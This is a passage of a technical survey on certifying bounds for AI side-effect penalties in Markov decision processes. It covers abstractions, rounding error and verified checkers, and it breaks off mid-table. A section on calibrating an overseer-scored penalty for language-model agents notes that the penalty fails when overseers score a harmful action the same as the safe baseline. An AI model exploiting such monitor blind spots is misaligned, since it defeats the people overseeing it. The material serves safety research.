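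The soundness proof for interval MDPs assumed that the ranges allow the true model. That assumption fails here because the large model has different states, so the proof needs an extra step. Suppose each group's lower number is at or below the true value of every member. For a member s and an action a, replacing the true value of each next state with its group's number can only reduce the expected value. The expectation then depends only on the probabilities of moving from s to each group. Those probabilities lie within the ranges, so the expectation is at least the worst-case expectation used in the lower run. Taking the best action and multiplying by γ preserves the order, so a lower run that starts from 0 never rises above the true value of any member. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers the upper run, and neither argument requires γ < 1.

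### Why averages are unsafe

A simpler method gives each group the average of its members' transition probabilities. In the glass example, *fast* then reaches the shelf from the group with probability 0.45, and repeating *fast* has a value of 0.802 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 1. The averaged model therefore gives a broken glass probability 1 of reaching the shelf, although the true probability is 0.

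Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that averaging guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound. In their counterexample, the true probability is 0.6. Merging two states lowers the computed value to 0.5, and merging a third state with them raises it to 1.

Adding an explicit error term can turn an averaged model's values into sound bounds. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines a distance between states based on how much their rewards and transitions differ. If every state in a group is within distance ε of a chosen centre, the averaged value is within 2ε/(c(1 − γ)) of the true one, where c is the weight that the distance gives to rewards. The theorem assumes that the weight on transitions is at least γ. Since c is at most 1, the error term at γ = 0.99 is at least 200ε.

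Averaged models can also supply policies, whose values in the large model are sound lower bounds on the optimal values. Schmidt and colleagues found near-perfect policies this way in almost half of their experiments, and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds in advance how far such a policy's value can fall below the optimal value.

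### Exact groups, intervals and games

Grouping states loses nothing if all members of each group have the same probability of moving to each group under every action, because each range then shrinks to a single number. To find the coarsest such grouping, a program starts with the target in one group and everything else in another, then keeps splitting groups whose members differ in these probabilities until none remain. If the model lists its transitions explicitly, each round of checks reads them once. Dean and colleagues work with models described by variables instead, where splitting a group is NP-hard in general.

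Grouping can greatly reduce the number of states when objects are interchangeable. If an agent can break any of 20 vases, the model has 2^20 states, or about a million. If the target is "all broken", only the number of broken vases matters, so 21 groups suffice, one for each possible count. The program must match actions by their effect, because breaking the first vase in one state may correspond to breaking the third in another.

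Relative reachability makes exact grouping harder to use, because the grouping depends on the target. If the target is "only the first five broken", one group holds every state in which any other vase is broken, and the remaining states are grouped by how many of the five are broken. Each target still needs at most 21 groups, but a single exact grouping that isolates every target would need one group per state.

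Interval abstractions let the states in a group differ, but they can lose information about which action works in which state. Suppose a group contains the squares to the left and right of a charger. Moving right reaches the charger from the left square but hits a wall from the right square, and moving left does the reverse. The abstraction therefore gives each action a success probability between 0 and 1. The lower run uses the worst square for each action, so it gives a bound of 0, although the agent can reach the charger in one step from either square.

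Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by treating the small model as a game. One player picks a state from the current group, and the agent sees which state it is before choosing an action. The first player works against the agent for the lower bound and helps the agent for the upper bound. In the charger example, both bounds equal the true value.

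| Grouped states | True values | Averages | Interval bounds | Game bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass on table or broken, γ = 0.9 | 0.818 and 0 | 0.802 | 0 to 0.890 | 0 to 0.890 |
| Left or right of charger, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.818 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Five corridor squares, γ = 0.99 | 0.882 to 0.927 | 0.885 | 0 to 0.975 | 0 to 0.975 |

Keeping the two kinds of choice separate is essential for these measures. If a program merges them, the lower bound becomes the lowest value that any policy achieves. An agent can usually avoid a target by waiting, so this bound would be 0 almost everywhere. Kattenbelt and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's smallest reachability is near 0 and its largest is near 1, so merging leaves only the interval from 0 to 1.

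An interval abstraction stores two numbers for each combination of group, action and successor group. A game abstraction stores every distinct set of options among a group's members, which in the worst case is as much data as the original model. For the same groups, the game abstraction's bounds are at least as tight as the interval abstraction's.

Both methods often give a useless lower bound for a group that takes several steps to cross, even when its members are nearly alike. The corridor row of the table shows this. It uses the slippery corridor from the section on cost, cut into groups of five squares, with two groups between the robot and the target group. Only the square at the end of a group leads into the next one. In the worst case the robot is always on one of the other four squares and never leaves the group, and in the best case it crosses each group with one successful move.

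### When the target is inside a group

Every state is a target in relative reachability, so most targets share a group with other states. Schmidt and colleagues treat a group as an abstract target for upper bounds if any of its members is a target, and for lower bounds only if all of them are. When the only target state shares a group with other states, no group meets the condition for lower bounds, so the lower bound is 0.

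A better lower bound requires knowing how easily the agent can move within the group. Let Y be the group that contains the target y, and let c be the smallest reachability of any member of Y from any other. Then

c · R(x; Y) ≤ R(x; y) ≤ R(x; Y).

The upper bound is the one already used for pooling targets. For the lower bound, the agent takes the best route into Y and then goes from its entry point to y. This second leg multiplies the value by at least c.

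In the slippery corridor, suppose Y consists of five neighbouring squares and the nearest is ten squares from the robot. At γ = 0.99, R(x; Y) is 0.882. The end squares of Y are four moves apart, so c is 0.951. Every target in Y therefore has a reachability between 0.839 and 0.882, which are the exact values for the farthest and nearest squares. If the robot is already in Y, the bounds are 0.951 and 1.

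If Y mixes squares where a vase is intact with squares where it is broken, c is 0 because the agent can't get from "broken" to "intact". The lower bound is then 0 for every target in the group. Groups should therefore contain only states between which the agent can move easily in both directions. With γ = 1, any group inside one end component has c = 1, which is why collapsing end components loses no precision.

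To compute c, the program can keep the agent inside the group, since this restriction can only lower the result. If the 10,000-state model is split into 100 groups of 100 states, this takes 10,000 optimisations over 100 states each, or about seven seconds at γ = 0.99. Optimising in the full model with each of the 100 groups as a target takes another seven seconds per bound, compared with eleven minutes for all 10,000 single-state targets.

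### Splitting the groups that cause the gap

If the bounds are too wide, the program can split some groups and try again. To decide which groups to split, it can bound each group's contribution to the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the starting group. For each group, it takes the action that the upper run chooses and computes the difference between that action's best-case and worst-case expectations, using the lower bounds as values in both. It then multiplies this difference by γ and by the expected discounted number of visits to the group in the upper run. Once both runs have converged, the gap at the starting group is at most the sum of these products over all groups.

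In the glass example, the difference for *fast* is 0.9, and the upper run visits the group 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.099 times. The product, 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.099 = 0.890, is the whole gap, and splitting the group removes it.

In the corridor, the whole gap comes from the group next to the target. Splitting that group into single squares lowers the upper bound for the farther group from 0.975 to 0.927, but leaves its lower bound at 0. The whole gap now comes from the farther group, and splitting it as well makes the values exact. The program can start from the old bounds, because a bound for a group is valid for each of its parts.

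*MeGARA* (2014), which covers abstractions of a related kind of model, uses a simpler rule. The bounds can differ only if the solutions that produce them make different choices in at least one group, so the program looks for groups to split among those where the choices differ. Any such rule is a heuristic. Dean and colleagues prove that deciding whether a grouping of a given size meets a tolerance is NP-complete, and note that their method can produce more groups for a looser tolerance than for a tighter one.

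The prototype of Kattenbelt and colleagues lists the full model before shrinking it. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a version of the loop that derives the game directly from a high-level description, so it can handle models that are too large to list, or even infinite. For a side-effect penalty, the transition ranges are the same for all targets, but the groups worth splitting differ between targets. A program that uses one grouping for all targets can add up each group's contributions over the targets before choosing which group to split.

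### Groups based on the causes of success

Schmidt and colleagues group states by the facts that decide their values. In their example, a taxi must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. The method first computes the value of every state and selects a set, such as the states with high values. It then finds causes, which are minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee a state is in that set, such as "the battery is not empty and the taxi is at the charging station". States that satisfy the same causes form a group. An iterative version repeats this for further sets.

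The one-pass version of the grouping kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 standard benchmarks, and the iterative version gave narrow bounds on 10 of 14. Interval abstractions gave useless bounds of width 1 in about half of the experiments, perhaps partly because of wide groups like those in the corridor. Game abstractions improved the bounds in about two thirds, often to a width of 0.

The method does not yet save work when computing a penalty, because finding the causes requires first solving the full model once for each target. Some searches for causes also exceeded a 12-hour limit. Schmidt and colleagues therefore reused causes from small models in larger versions. The groupings stayed below 20% of the original size, but some of the resulting policies were as bad as possible. The interval and game bounds remain sound even then, because their proofs hold for any grouping.

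### Making continuous systems finite

A moving robot has infinitely many positions, so its states can only be listed in groups. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) divides the state space into regions and the possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, into cells of known probability. For each region, action and cell, the program computes a landing set that contains every state the system could move to. The lower bound on the probability of moving to region r is the total probability of the cells whose landing sets lie entirely inside r. The upper bound is the total probability of the cells whose landing sets intersect r.

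Their example has six regions in a row and five cells with probability 1/5 each. The first cell's landing set overlaps regions 1 and 2, the second's overlaps regions 2 and 3, and so on. No landing set fits inside one region, so the lowest probability for every region is 0. The highest is 1/5 for the end regions and 2/5 for the others. These ranges permit a distribution that puts all the probability on regions 1 to 3, since 1/5 + 2/5 + 2/5 = 1. That distribution is impossible because the fifth cell always leads to region 5 or 6.

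Multi-interval models exclude such cases by adding ranges for clusters of regions. Set-valued models instead keep each cell's probability and, in the worst case, assign it to one of the regions that the cell's landing set touches. Suppose the six regions have values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The ordinary interval model puts the expected value between 0.24 and 0.76. The set-valued model averages the lower value of each pair for the lower bound and the higher value for the upper bound, which gives 0.4 to 0.6. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and cells, set-valued models are at least as tight as multi-interval ones, whatever the clusters.

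Their tests measured the average gap and the time to solve the model:

| System | Regions | Interval | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in two dimensions | 901 | 0.156 (0.6 min) | 0.099 (3.7 min) | 0.083 (0.7 min) |
| Vehicle in three dimensions, 37 cells | 27,001 | 0.885 (4.7 min) | 0.740 (348 min) | 0.558 (10.6 min) |
| Same vehicle, 101 cells | 27,001 | 0.497 (6.8 min) | over 360 min | 0.260 (24 min) |
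| Temperature in four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 (1.1 min) | 0.102 (110 min) | 0.021 (6.8 min) |

Multi-interval models are slow because each update requires solving a linear program, while an update in a set-valued model only requires finding the lowest or highest value in each landing set.

The upper values in these tests bound the success of one computed controller. Another controller might do better, so they are not upper bounds on reachability. A penalty would need an upper run that also maximises over actions, which could widen the gaps. If the real agent can choose from a continuous range of inputs, the upper run must cover all of them, whereas a few representative inputs are enough for a lower bound. The abstract actions of Riccardi and colleagues each stand for a set of inputs, so they could cover the full range if the upper run used the best input in each set. In most systems with continuous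 noise, the chance of hitting one exact state is zero, so the targets have to be regions, and the penalty depends on how the designer draws them.

### Factored models from data

In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) build interval models without knowing the equations of motion. They assume independent noise in each coordinate and a known limit on how fast its next value can change with the current state and input. They store separate ranges for each coordinate instead of ranges for every combination.

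For each region and action, the method works as follows:

1. Collect the recorded transitions that start in the region under similar inputs.
2. Widen each recorded landing point into a box that covers every landing point possible from the region under the same noise.
3. For each interval on each axis, count the boxes that lie inside it along that axis and the boxes that touch it.
4. Turn these counts into lower and upper probabilities with a standard confidence interval for proportions.

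As with the counts in the previous section, all the ranges hold at once with 95% confidence.

With κ intervals on each of n axes, a model without factoring needs 2κ^(2n) numbers per action, and a factored one needs 2nκ^(n+1). These formulas give a 6,750-fold reduction for a robot with four coordinates and 30 intervals on each, but the measured reduction was 23.6-fold because both programs used sparse storage. The unfactored method ran out of memory when computing guarantees for this robot, while the factored one guaranteed an 87% chance of success with 25,000 samples per region and action. For a vehicle with three coordinates, factoring raised the guarantee from 56% to 76% when both methods used 5,000 samples per region and action. The vehicle model has 125,000 regions and nine actions, so this requires 5.6 billion samples, which is realistic only with a simulator.

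These results are lower bounds. Upper bounds from the same data would be weak where a penalty depends on them, because a transition that never occurs in the data still gets an upper probability above 0, about 0.0009 with 25,000 samples in the three-coordinate model. If that transition would mend a broken vase, the upper bound on the discounted reachability of "intact" from "broken" is about 0.08 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 it is 1, because the agent can keep trying forever. Data alone therefore cannot prove that an option is permanently gone, so someone who knows that the transition is impossible has to set its probability to 0.

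## Turning value bounds into a bound on the penalty

Let L′ and U′ be the lower and upper bounds on a target's reachability from the baseline state, and L and U the bounds from the current state. The loss in reachability is at most U′ − L, the highest possible baseline value minus the lowest possible current one, and at least L′ − U. For example, if the reachability is between 0.80 and 0.83 from the baseline state and between 0.40 and 0.42 from the current state, the loss is between 0.38 and 0.43. Subtracting one lower bound from the other gives 0.40, which is not a bound because the true loss could be higher or lower.

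### Rules for each penalty

The same reasoning gives a rule for each measure. For auxiliary rewards, L and U bound Q_i(s, a), and L′ and U′ bound Q_i(s, ∅), the value of doing nothing first.

| Quantity for one target or reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reachability | max(L′ − U, 0) | max(U′ − L, 0) |
| Absolute change in auxiliary value | max(L′ − U, L − U′, 0) | max(U′ − L, U − L′) |
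| Future-task value | L · L′ | min(U, U′) |

The third row also holds in models with randomness. The later of the two arrival times is at most their sum, and because the agents move independently, the expected discount for that sum is the product of their reachabilities.

To bound relative reachability, the program sums the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over all targets, then divides each sum by the number of states. For delayed effects, it first takes weighted averages of L and U along the path that the world follows under inaction. The weights are nonnegative, so the averages are still bounds. Krakovna and colleagues print a recursion for this average with an extra factor of 1 − γ, which contradicts their definition. In a world where nothing changes under inaction, the printed version returns about a hundredth of the correct value at γ = 0.99, so an upper bound based on it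 would be unsound.

The attainable utility penalty also has a divisor, the sum of the auxiliary values of doing nothing. The program needs a positive lower bound on this sum, since otherwise it cannot rule out an arbitrarily large penalty. If the total change lies between A and B, and the divisor lies between C and D with C above 0, then the penalty lies between A/D and B/C.

This rule loses precision because the value of doing nothing appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Turner and colleagues point out that an action that ends the episode leaves every auxiliary value at zero, so its penalty is exactly 1. If the denominator is only known to lie between 90 and 110, the rule gives a range of 0.82 to 1.22 for this penalty.

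A program that only has to check a cap c can avoid the division. The penalty is at most c exactly when the sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| − c · Q_i(s, ∅) over all rewards is at most zero. For c up to 1, each term is at most

max(U − (1 + c) · L′, (1 − c) · U′ − L).

The cap c holds if these terms sum to zero or less. For the action that ends the episode, U and L are 0, so every term is 0 at c = 1. This proves the cap of 1 however uncertain the divisor is.

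### Why lower bounds alone are not enough

As noted in the first section, Krakovna and colleagues' agents used reachability estimates that started at zero and, in a deterministic world, never exceeded the true values. The two-vase model shows how wrong the resulting penalty can be.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent's first action breaks the first vase. The agent has seen only the transition from "both intact" to "only first broken". It estimates a loss of 1 for "both intact" and none for the other targets, so the estimated penalty is 0.25. The true penalty is 0.475, because the agent has also lost "only second broken", a state it did not know it could reach. If the room also contains the pot of glue that mends a vase in one step, the true penalty is 0.0475, and the same estimate is about five times too high.

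The sound conclusion from this one transition is much weaker. Reaching a different state takes at least one step, so 0.9 is an upper bound wherever the agent has no better information. With this bound, the rules above put the penalty between 0.025 and 0.7.

Estimation errors of this kind probably affected one published result. Krakovna and colleagues learned auxiliary values with updates that could only raise them. In the conveyor-belt world, an agent with a discounted penalty on losses of auxiliary value sometimes left the rescued vase off the belt, although the inaction baseline gave it a reason to put the vase back. This surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who suspect that the values had not converged. The error happened to improve the agent's behaviour, but there is no reason to expect that from lower bounds in general.

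### The error budget

If the two values for a target have gaps g′ and g, the bounds on its loss are at most g′ + g apart. The gap on relative reachability is therefore at most the average of g′ + g over all targets. Even a small gap can matter, because the penalty for serious damage can also be very small.

In a model with a million states, an action that permanently loses 500 states that were easy to reach has a penalty of about 0.0005. Suppose every value has a gap of 0.001. An action that changes no reachability can then have an upper bound of 0.002 on its penalty, since each target may add 0.001 from the baseline value and 0.001 from the current one. The upper bound for the harmful action can be 0.0025. Both upper bounds come mostly from computational error, and the harmless action's upper bound is four times the harmful action's true penalty.

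The lower bounds are much better. For each lost state, the lower bound on the loss is at least about 0.998, so the lower bound on the harmful action's penalty is about 0.000499. With a cap of 0.0003, the program can already prove that the harmful action exceeds the cap, but not yet that the harmless action stays under it.

For an action with true penalty p and a gap of g on every value, the upper bound is at most p + 2g. It is sure to be below the cap c if

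g < (c − p)/2.

For the harmless action, g must be below 0.00015. At γ = 0.99, value iteration guarantees this after 877 sweeps, compared with 688 for a gap of 0.001. Even a cap of half a millionth, low enough to detect the loss of one state in a million, takes only 1,513 sweeps. Extra precision takes few additional sweeps when the gap comes from stopping early, but more sweeps do not reduce a gap that comes from grouped states or uncertain probabilities.

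Graph analysis can provide the missing precision without any sweeps. A target that the agent cannot reach from the baseline has a loss of exactly zero. If 900,000 of the million targets are unreachable, the other 100,000 can add at most 0.0002 to the harmless action's upper bound even with the original gap of 0.001, which is under the cap. At γ = 1, two states in the same end component have the same reachability for every target, so moving between them has a penalty of exactly zero.

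Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback, which also helps. If each of the 500 states has 100 times the weight of any other state and the weights add up to 1, losing all 500 gives a penalty of about 0.048. The harmless action's upper bound is still at most 0.002. But the designer then has to decide which states matter, a decision these penalties were partly meant to avoid.

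Better precision cannot fix a penalty that ranks actions badly. Suppose an action takes the agent one step further from half of the million states, whose average reachability was 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the true penalty for this action is 0.0025, five times the penalty for permanently losing the 500 states. At the laboratory robot's discount, the penalty for moving one step further from half of the states is at most 0.000012.

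### Two values that depend on the same unknown

The rules so far treat the two values as independent, which can make the bounds much too wide when both values depend on the same uncertain probability. In the interval retry model, each attempt from x reaches y with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and γ = 0.9. If x is the baseline state and the current state w leads to x in one certain step, the reachability of y from w is always 0.9 times its reachability from x.

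| Success probability | From baseline x | From current state w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 0.084 |
| Separate bounds | 0.783 to 0.844 | 0.704 to 0.759 | 0.023 to 0.139 |

The separate bounds are sound, but they combine a success probability of 0.6 from one state with 0.4 from the other. No single model has both, and the resulting interval is 19 times as wide as the one that single models allow.

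The bounds on a single discounted reachability are the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or change at every visit (see the section on probability ranges). Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) prove the same for undiscounted reachability in models without actions, in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*. The table shows that this does not extend to differences. For a penalty, fixed probabilities are usually the right assumption, because the baseline describes what would have happened in the same room with the same gripper.

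Adding up bounds for separate targets can widen the total bounds for the same reason. Suppose the only action in the baseline state leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise, with p between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent can reach neither from the current state. At γ = 1, the two losses are p and 1 − p, which always add up to 1, but adding their separate bounds gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

The baseline test from the section on cost avoids some of this. In every allowed model, the loss is at most (1 − R(s; s′)) · R(s′; y). Here the agent is certain to get from w back to x in one step, so the first factor is exactly 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.1 × 0.844 = 0.084, the best possible. The product equals the loss if every route from the current state to the target passes through the baseline state, as here, so the same formula also gives the lower bound of 0.078.

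Another option is to split the range of success probabilities into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, compute bounds for each half, and keep the lowest and highest results. This narrows the interval for the loss to between 0.046 and 0.114. But halving the ranges of ten unknown probabilities produces 1,024 cases. If there are only a few candidate models, the program can subtract within each one and then take the lowest and highest differences. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines a policy's worst-case regret over a finite list of models this way. The result covers only the listed models, not those in between.

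### Why joint optimisation is harder

Value iteration can choose the worst probabilities one state at a time because it follows a single value function. To maximize the difference between two values, the same probabilities must make one value high and the other low, so the best choice at one state depends on the choices elsewhere. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites proofs that finding the best policy is NP-hard when probabilities can restrict one another in arbitrary ways. The usual guarantee of an efficient method therefore no longer applies, although this does not prove that every difference of two values is hard to maximize.

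In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) ask whether some policy makes a weighted sum of reachability probabilities, each with a possibly different start state, exceed a limit. A policy with memory can remember where it started and behave differently in each case, so the sum splits into one optimisation per start state. Comparing two probabilities then takes polynomial time.

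For policies without memory or randomness, even deciding whether one can make two probabilities equal is NP-complete. Gerlach and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard for inequalities, which a bound requires.

One can treat each unknown probability as a choice made by a policy. Separate bounds let that choice depend on the start state, as a policy with memory can, but a single fixed model does not. This analogy is not a proof, because a range allows every value between its ends, while the hardness results concern policies that pick one action in each state.

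Gerlach and colleagues use the same idea to study a method of getting fair results from a biased coin. The method tosses the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. For any fixed bias, it returns heads and tails with equal probability. If the chance of heads can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, their program shows that the two probabilities can differ, but by at most 0.05. Working out the worst case by hand gives a difference of about 0.042, all of which comes from letting the bias vary.

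Their program cannot compute a loss of reachability directly. A loss compares the best policy from the baseline with the best policy from the current state, but the program checks whether some pair of policies makes the difference large. That pair could include a policy that avoids the target from the current state. The program does not handle questions that combine "for some policy" with "for every policy". This limitation does not matter if the model is fully known, because one can bound the two best values separately and subtract.

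*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) extends the method to several comparisons at once. If a single policy has to serve all of them, the running time can grow exponentially with the number of different target sets, which would be infeasible for a penalty with thousands of targets. Relative reachability avoids this because each target has its own best policy.

### Three verdicts for a cap

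For a cap on the penalty, the bounds lead to one of three verdicts:

- **Certified below:** the upper bound is at or below the cap.
- **Certified above:** the lower bound is above the cap.
- **Undecided:** the cap lies between the two bounds.

The 2025 program of Gerlach and colleagues has the same structure and returns "true", "false" or "inconclusive". Its solver computes a single number with a relative error of at most one in a million, so they widen that number into a lower and an upper bound before comparing these with the limit. In their tests, a model with 8 million states took 48 seconds, most of it spent building the model. Another with only 250,000 states took 23 minutes because its many loops slowed convergence.

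If the agent takes only actions certified below the cap, an undecided verdict has the same immediate effect as a failure. The agent does nothing or asks a person. Loose bounds then make the agent less useful, but they do not let it exceed the cap in the model.

To settle an undecided case, the program can rank the targets by weight times (g′ + g) and work on the largest contributions first. The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If the sweeps stopped early, the program can continue them. If a group contains states with very different values, it can split the group. If the probabilities are uncertain, it can use more data, run the baseline test or split the ranges. If the true penalty equals the cap, the program may never settle the question with approximate bounds, so it needs exact arithmetic or a slightly different cap.

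### Calibrating the penalty during use

None of this works without a listed model, and nobody can list the states of the world in which an agent built on a language model edits software or answers email. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a statistical guarantee for such cases. They keep the form of the attainable utility penalty and adjust its weight λ while the agent is running:

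1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score. One proposal is always a safe baseline, such as deferring to a person.
2. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score every proposal. An action's penalty is the total absolute difference between its scores and the baseline's.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty.
4. Someone or something measures the resulting loss, a number from 0 to 1. The weight λ then changes by η · (loss − α), where α is the target for the average loss and η is a step size.

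Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ* a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

The proof relies on λ being bounded above. Once λ reaches λ*, the agent takes only the baseline action, which causes no loss, so λ stops rising. Since every loss above the target raises λ, the total excess loss is also bounded.

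The guarantee is weak at first. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 1, η = 0.1 and a target of 0.05, it allows an average loss of up to 0.16 over the first 100 actions and up to 0.051 over the first 10,000. In a text-based game with a target of 5%, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 6.2% over 100 steps, compared with 21.5% without a penalty.

The theorem assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, that every other proposal has a positive penalty, and that the algorithm observes each loss. The last assumption can be relaxed. A delay of up to D steps adds at most D/n to the bound, and random errors in the measured loss add a term that shrinks as n grows. The theorem makes no assumption about how situations arise, and the overseers need not be accurate. But if they give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, no weight will deter the agent from it.

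This guarantee applies to the average observed loss, whereas a sound bound applies to the penalty of each action, including the first. A 1% target permits about a hundred complete failures in 10,000 actions. That may be acceptable for small mistakes that people notice and repair, such as a bad edit that a test catches. The method is poorly suited to permanent damage, because λ rises only after the harm has happened. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

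In a listed model, the two approaches can be combined. Overman and Bayati also prove that if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action's utility exceeds the baseline's by more than B, then a weight of B/κ prevents all harmful choices. Sound lower bounds on the penalty can provide κ before the agent first acts. If B is 1 and every harmful action loses at least 500 of the million states, the lower bound of 0.000499 gives a weight of about 2,004. But the same weight applies to harmless actions. At γ = 0.99, the step with a penalty of 0.0025 would have a weighted penalty of about 5, so the agent would never take it.

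## Checking the computed bounds independently

All these verdicts depend on computed numbers, and a program can return a wrong bound even if its algorithm is sound on paper. The published algorithm may contain an error, or the code may not match it. Even correct code has to round its numbers, and it may round them in the wrong direction.

### How a sound algorithm returns a wrong bound

Suppose a target is three deterministic steps away, γ is 0.9, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest two-decimal number. Value iteration from below then gives 0.9 one step away, 0.81 two steps away and 0.73 three steps away, so the supposed lower bound is above the true reachability of 0.729.

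Computers usually keep about 16 digits, but rounding can still change a verdict. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested a small model in which the true probability is 1/2 + 10^−18. The next number above 1/2 that the computer can store is about 10^−16 away, so it stores the result as exactly 1/2. Storm wrongly reported that the probability is at most 1/2, even with its sound algorithm, and was right only when it used exact fractions. PRISM's result with interval iteration depended on the requested precision.

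When γ < 1 and rounding changes each updated value by at most δ, the total error stays below δ/(1 − γ), because every sweep shrinks the earlier errors by the factor γ. For actions with two outcomes and values up to 1, δ is below 10^−15. The total error is then below 10^−10 even at the laboratory robot's discount, and a program can widen its bounds by that amount. At γ = 1 this limit no longer applies, and the error can be as large as on the two-corridor chain, where the linear programs returned 0.5 instead of 2/3.

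Coding errors are probably the greater danger, since nothing limits their size. Kohlen and colleagues report that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs. The omission mentioned earlier in Quatmann and Katoen's pseudocode affects only one of 78 benchmark models, so a developer who tested the code on ten of those models, chosen at random, would miss the error 87% of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a program can also inherit errors from outside software, such as commercial linear programming solvers.

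### Rounding in the safe direction

Hartmanns handles rounding error by rounding every operation down in the lower run and up in the upper run. In the two-decimal example, this gives 0.72 and 0.73, which enclose 0.729. The rule also applies to the model's probabilities. A computer cannot store 1/10 exactly in binary, so the lower run uses the nearest storable number below it and the upper run uses the nearest one above. For a penalty, the program must also round the final subtractions, with U′ − L rounded up and L′ − U rounded down.

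Rounding may stop the bounds from improving before they reach the requested gap. In the retry model with two decimals, the lower bound stops at 0.81 and the upper bound at 0.83, because each further update rounds back to the same number. The program must therefore also stop when a sweep changes nothing, and report the gap it has reached.

On an Intel laptop, Hartmanns found that switching the rounding direction with direct processor instructions roughly doubled the running time, and that the standard library function was far slower. Newer processors have instructions that set the rounding direction for each operation, and using them removed almost all of the overhead. On older processors, a program can update all the lower bounds first and then all the upper bounds, so that it switches only twice per sweep. On the model with probability 1/2 + 10^−18, every version with safe rounding returned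 "unknown", which corresponds to the undecided verdict for a penalty.

Safe rounding is also easy to get wrong. Compilers rearrange calculations to save time, and may reuse a result computed before the program switched rounding direction, even though the program needs it rounded the new way. Hartmanns inspected the compiled code by hand to rule this out.

### A program with a machine-checked proof

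Kohlen and colleagues replace such inspection with a proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a person writes definitions and the main proof steps and the computer fills in the rest. A small core checks every inference, so an error elsewhere in Isabelle cannot make the core accept a false theorem.

The proof works by refinement. It first shows that interval iteration is correct for real numbers, then replaces each abstract part with a more concrete one and shows that the result still meets the specification. One of these steps replaces each real number with a stored number known to be a lower or upper bound on it. This works only for nonnegative numbers, such as probabilities. If negative numbers were allowed, −2 would be a lower bound on 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 would not be a lower bound on 1 × 1.

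The last step produces code in LLVM, an intermediate language that a compiler turns into machine code. The final theorem states that, for any well-formed input, the two lists this code returns are lower and upper bounds on the true probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that the bounds are close together, because rounding can keep them from converging.

Kohlen and colleagues built the verified code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between a million and 100 million states. They compared it with two unverified versions, one in C# with ordinary rounding and one in C with safe rounding. The verified program was about as fast as both. It narrowed the gap between the bounds to one in a million on every problem, and no run hit the ten-minute limit. It used about 20% more memory than the C# version and almost the same amount as the C version. The times cover only the iteration, since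 all three versions share the steps before it.

Those earlier steps are the main gap in the guarantee. The proof does not cover the code that reads the model and lists its states, the preparation that collapses end components, or the short piece of code that converts fractions into rounded numbers. It also does not cover the compiler or the processor.

Separate proofs cover part of the preparation. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich verified the search for end components in *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*. Kohlen (2025) later provided proofs for a chain of programs that includes the preparation step, in the artifact for *A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline*. Those proofs are for the smallest probability of reaching a target. An agent avoiding the target can stay in an end component forever, so the program can treat such components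 as failures. Penalties require the largest probability, and to compute it the program must keep the exits from these components.

When γ is below 1, the modeller can avoid this preparation by adding a failure state. Every action outside the target leads there with probability 1 − γ, and the action's original transition probabilities are multiplied by γ. If the modeller also makes the target impossible to leave, the ordinary probability of reaching it equals the discounted reachability in the original model. Every step outside the target can now end in failure, so the only end components are the target and the failure state, and neither needs collapsing.

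Auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 fit the same scheme. The run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, and if it ends, it ends in success with probability equal to the reward at that step. The probability of success is then (1 − γ) times the auxiliary value. At γ = 0.996, a gap of one in a million on this probability becomes a gap of 0.00025 on the value. The verified program could therefore compute both kinds of value that the penalties need, although nobody seems to have used it for this.

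### What a certificate contains

A verified program helps only readers who trust that it ran on the stated model. A certificate lets them check the result themselves, whatever program produced it. Chatterjee and colleagues store the following data for each target:

| Bound on the largest reachability | Stored for each state | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
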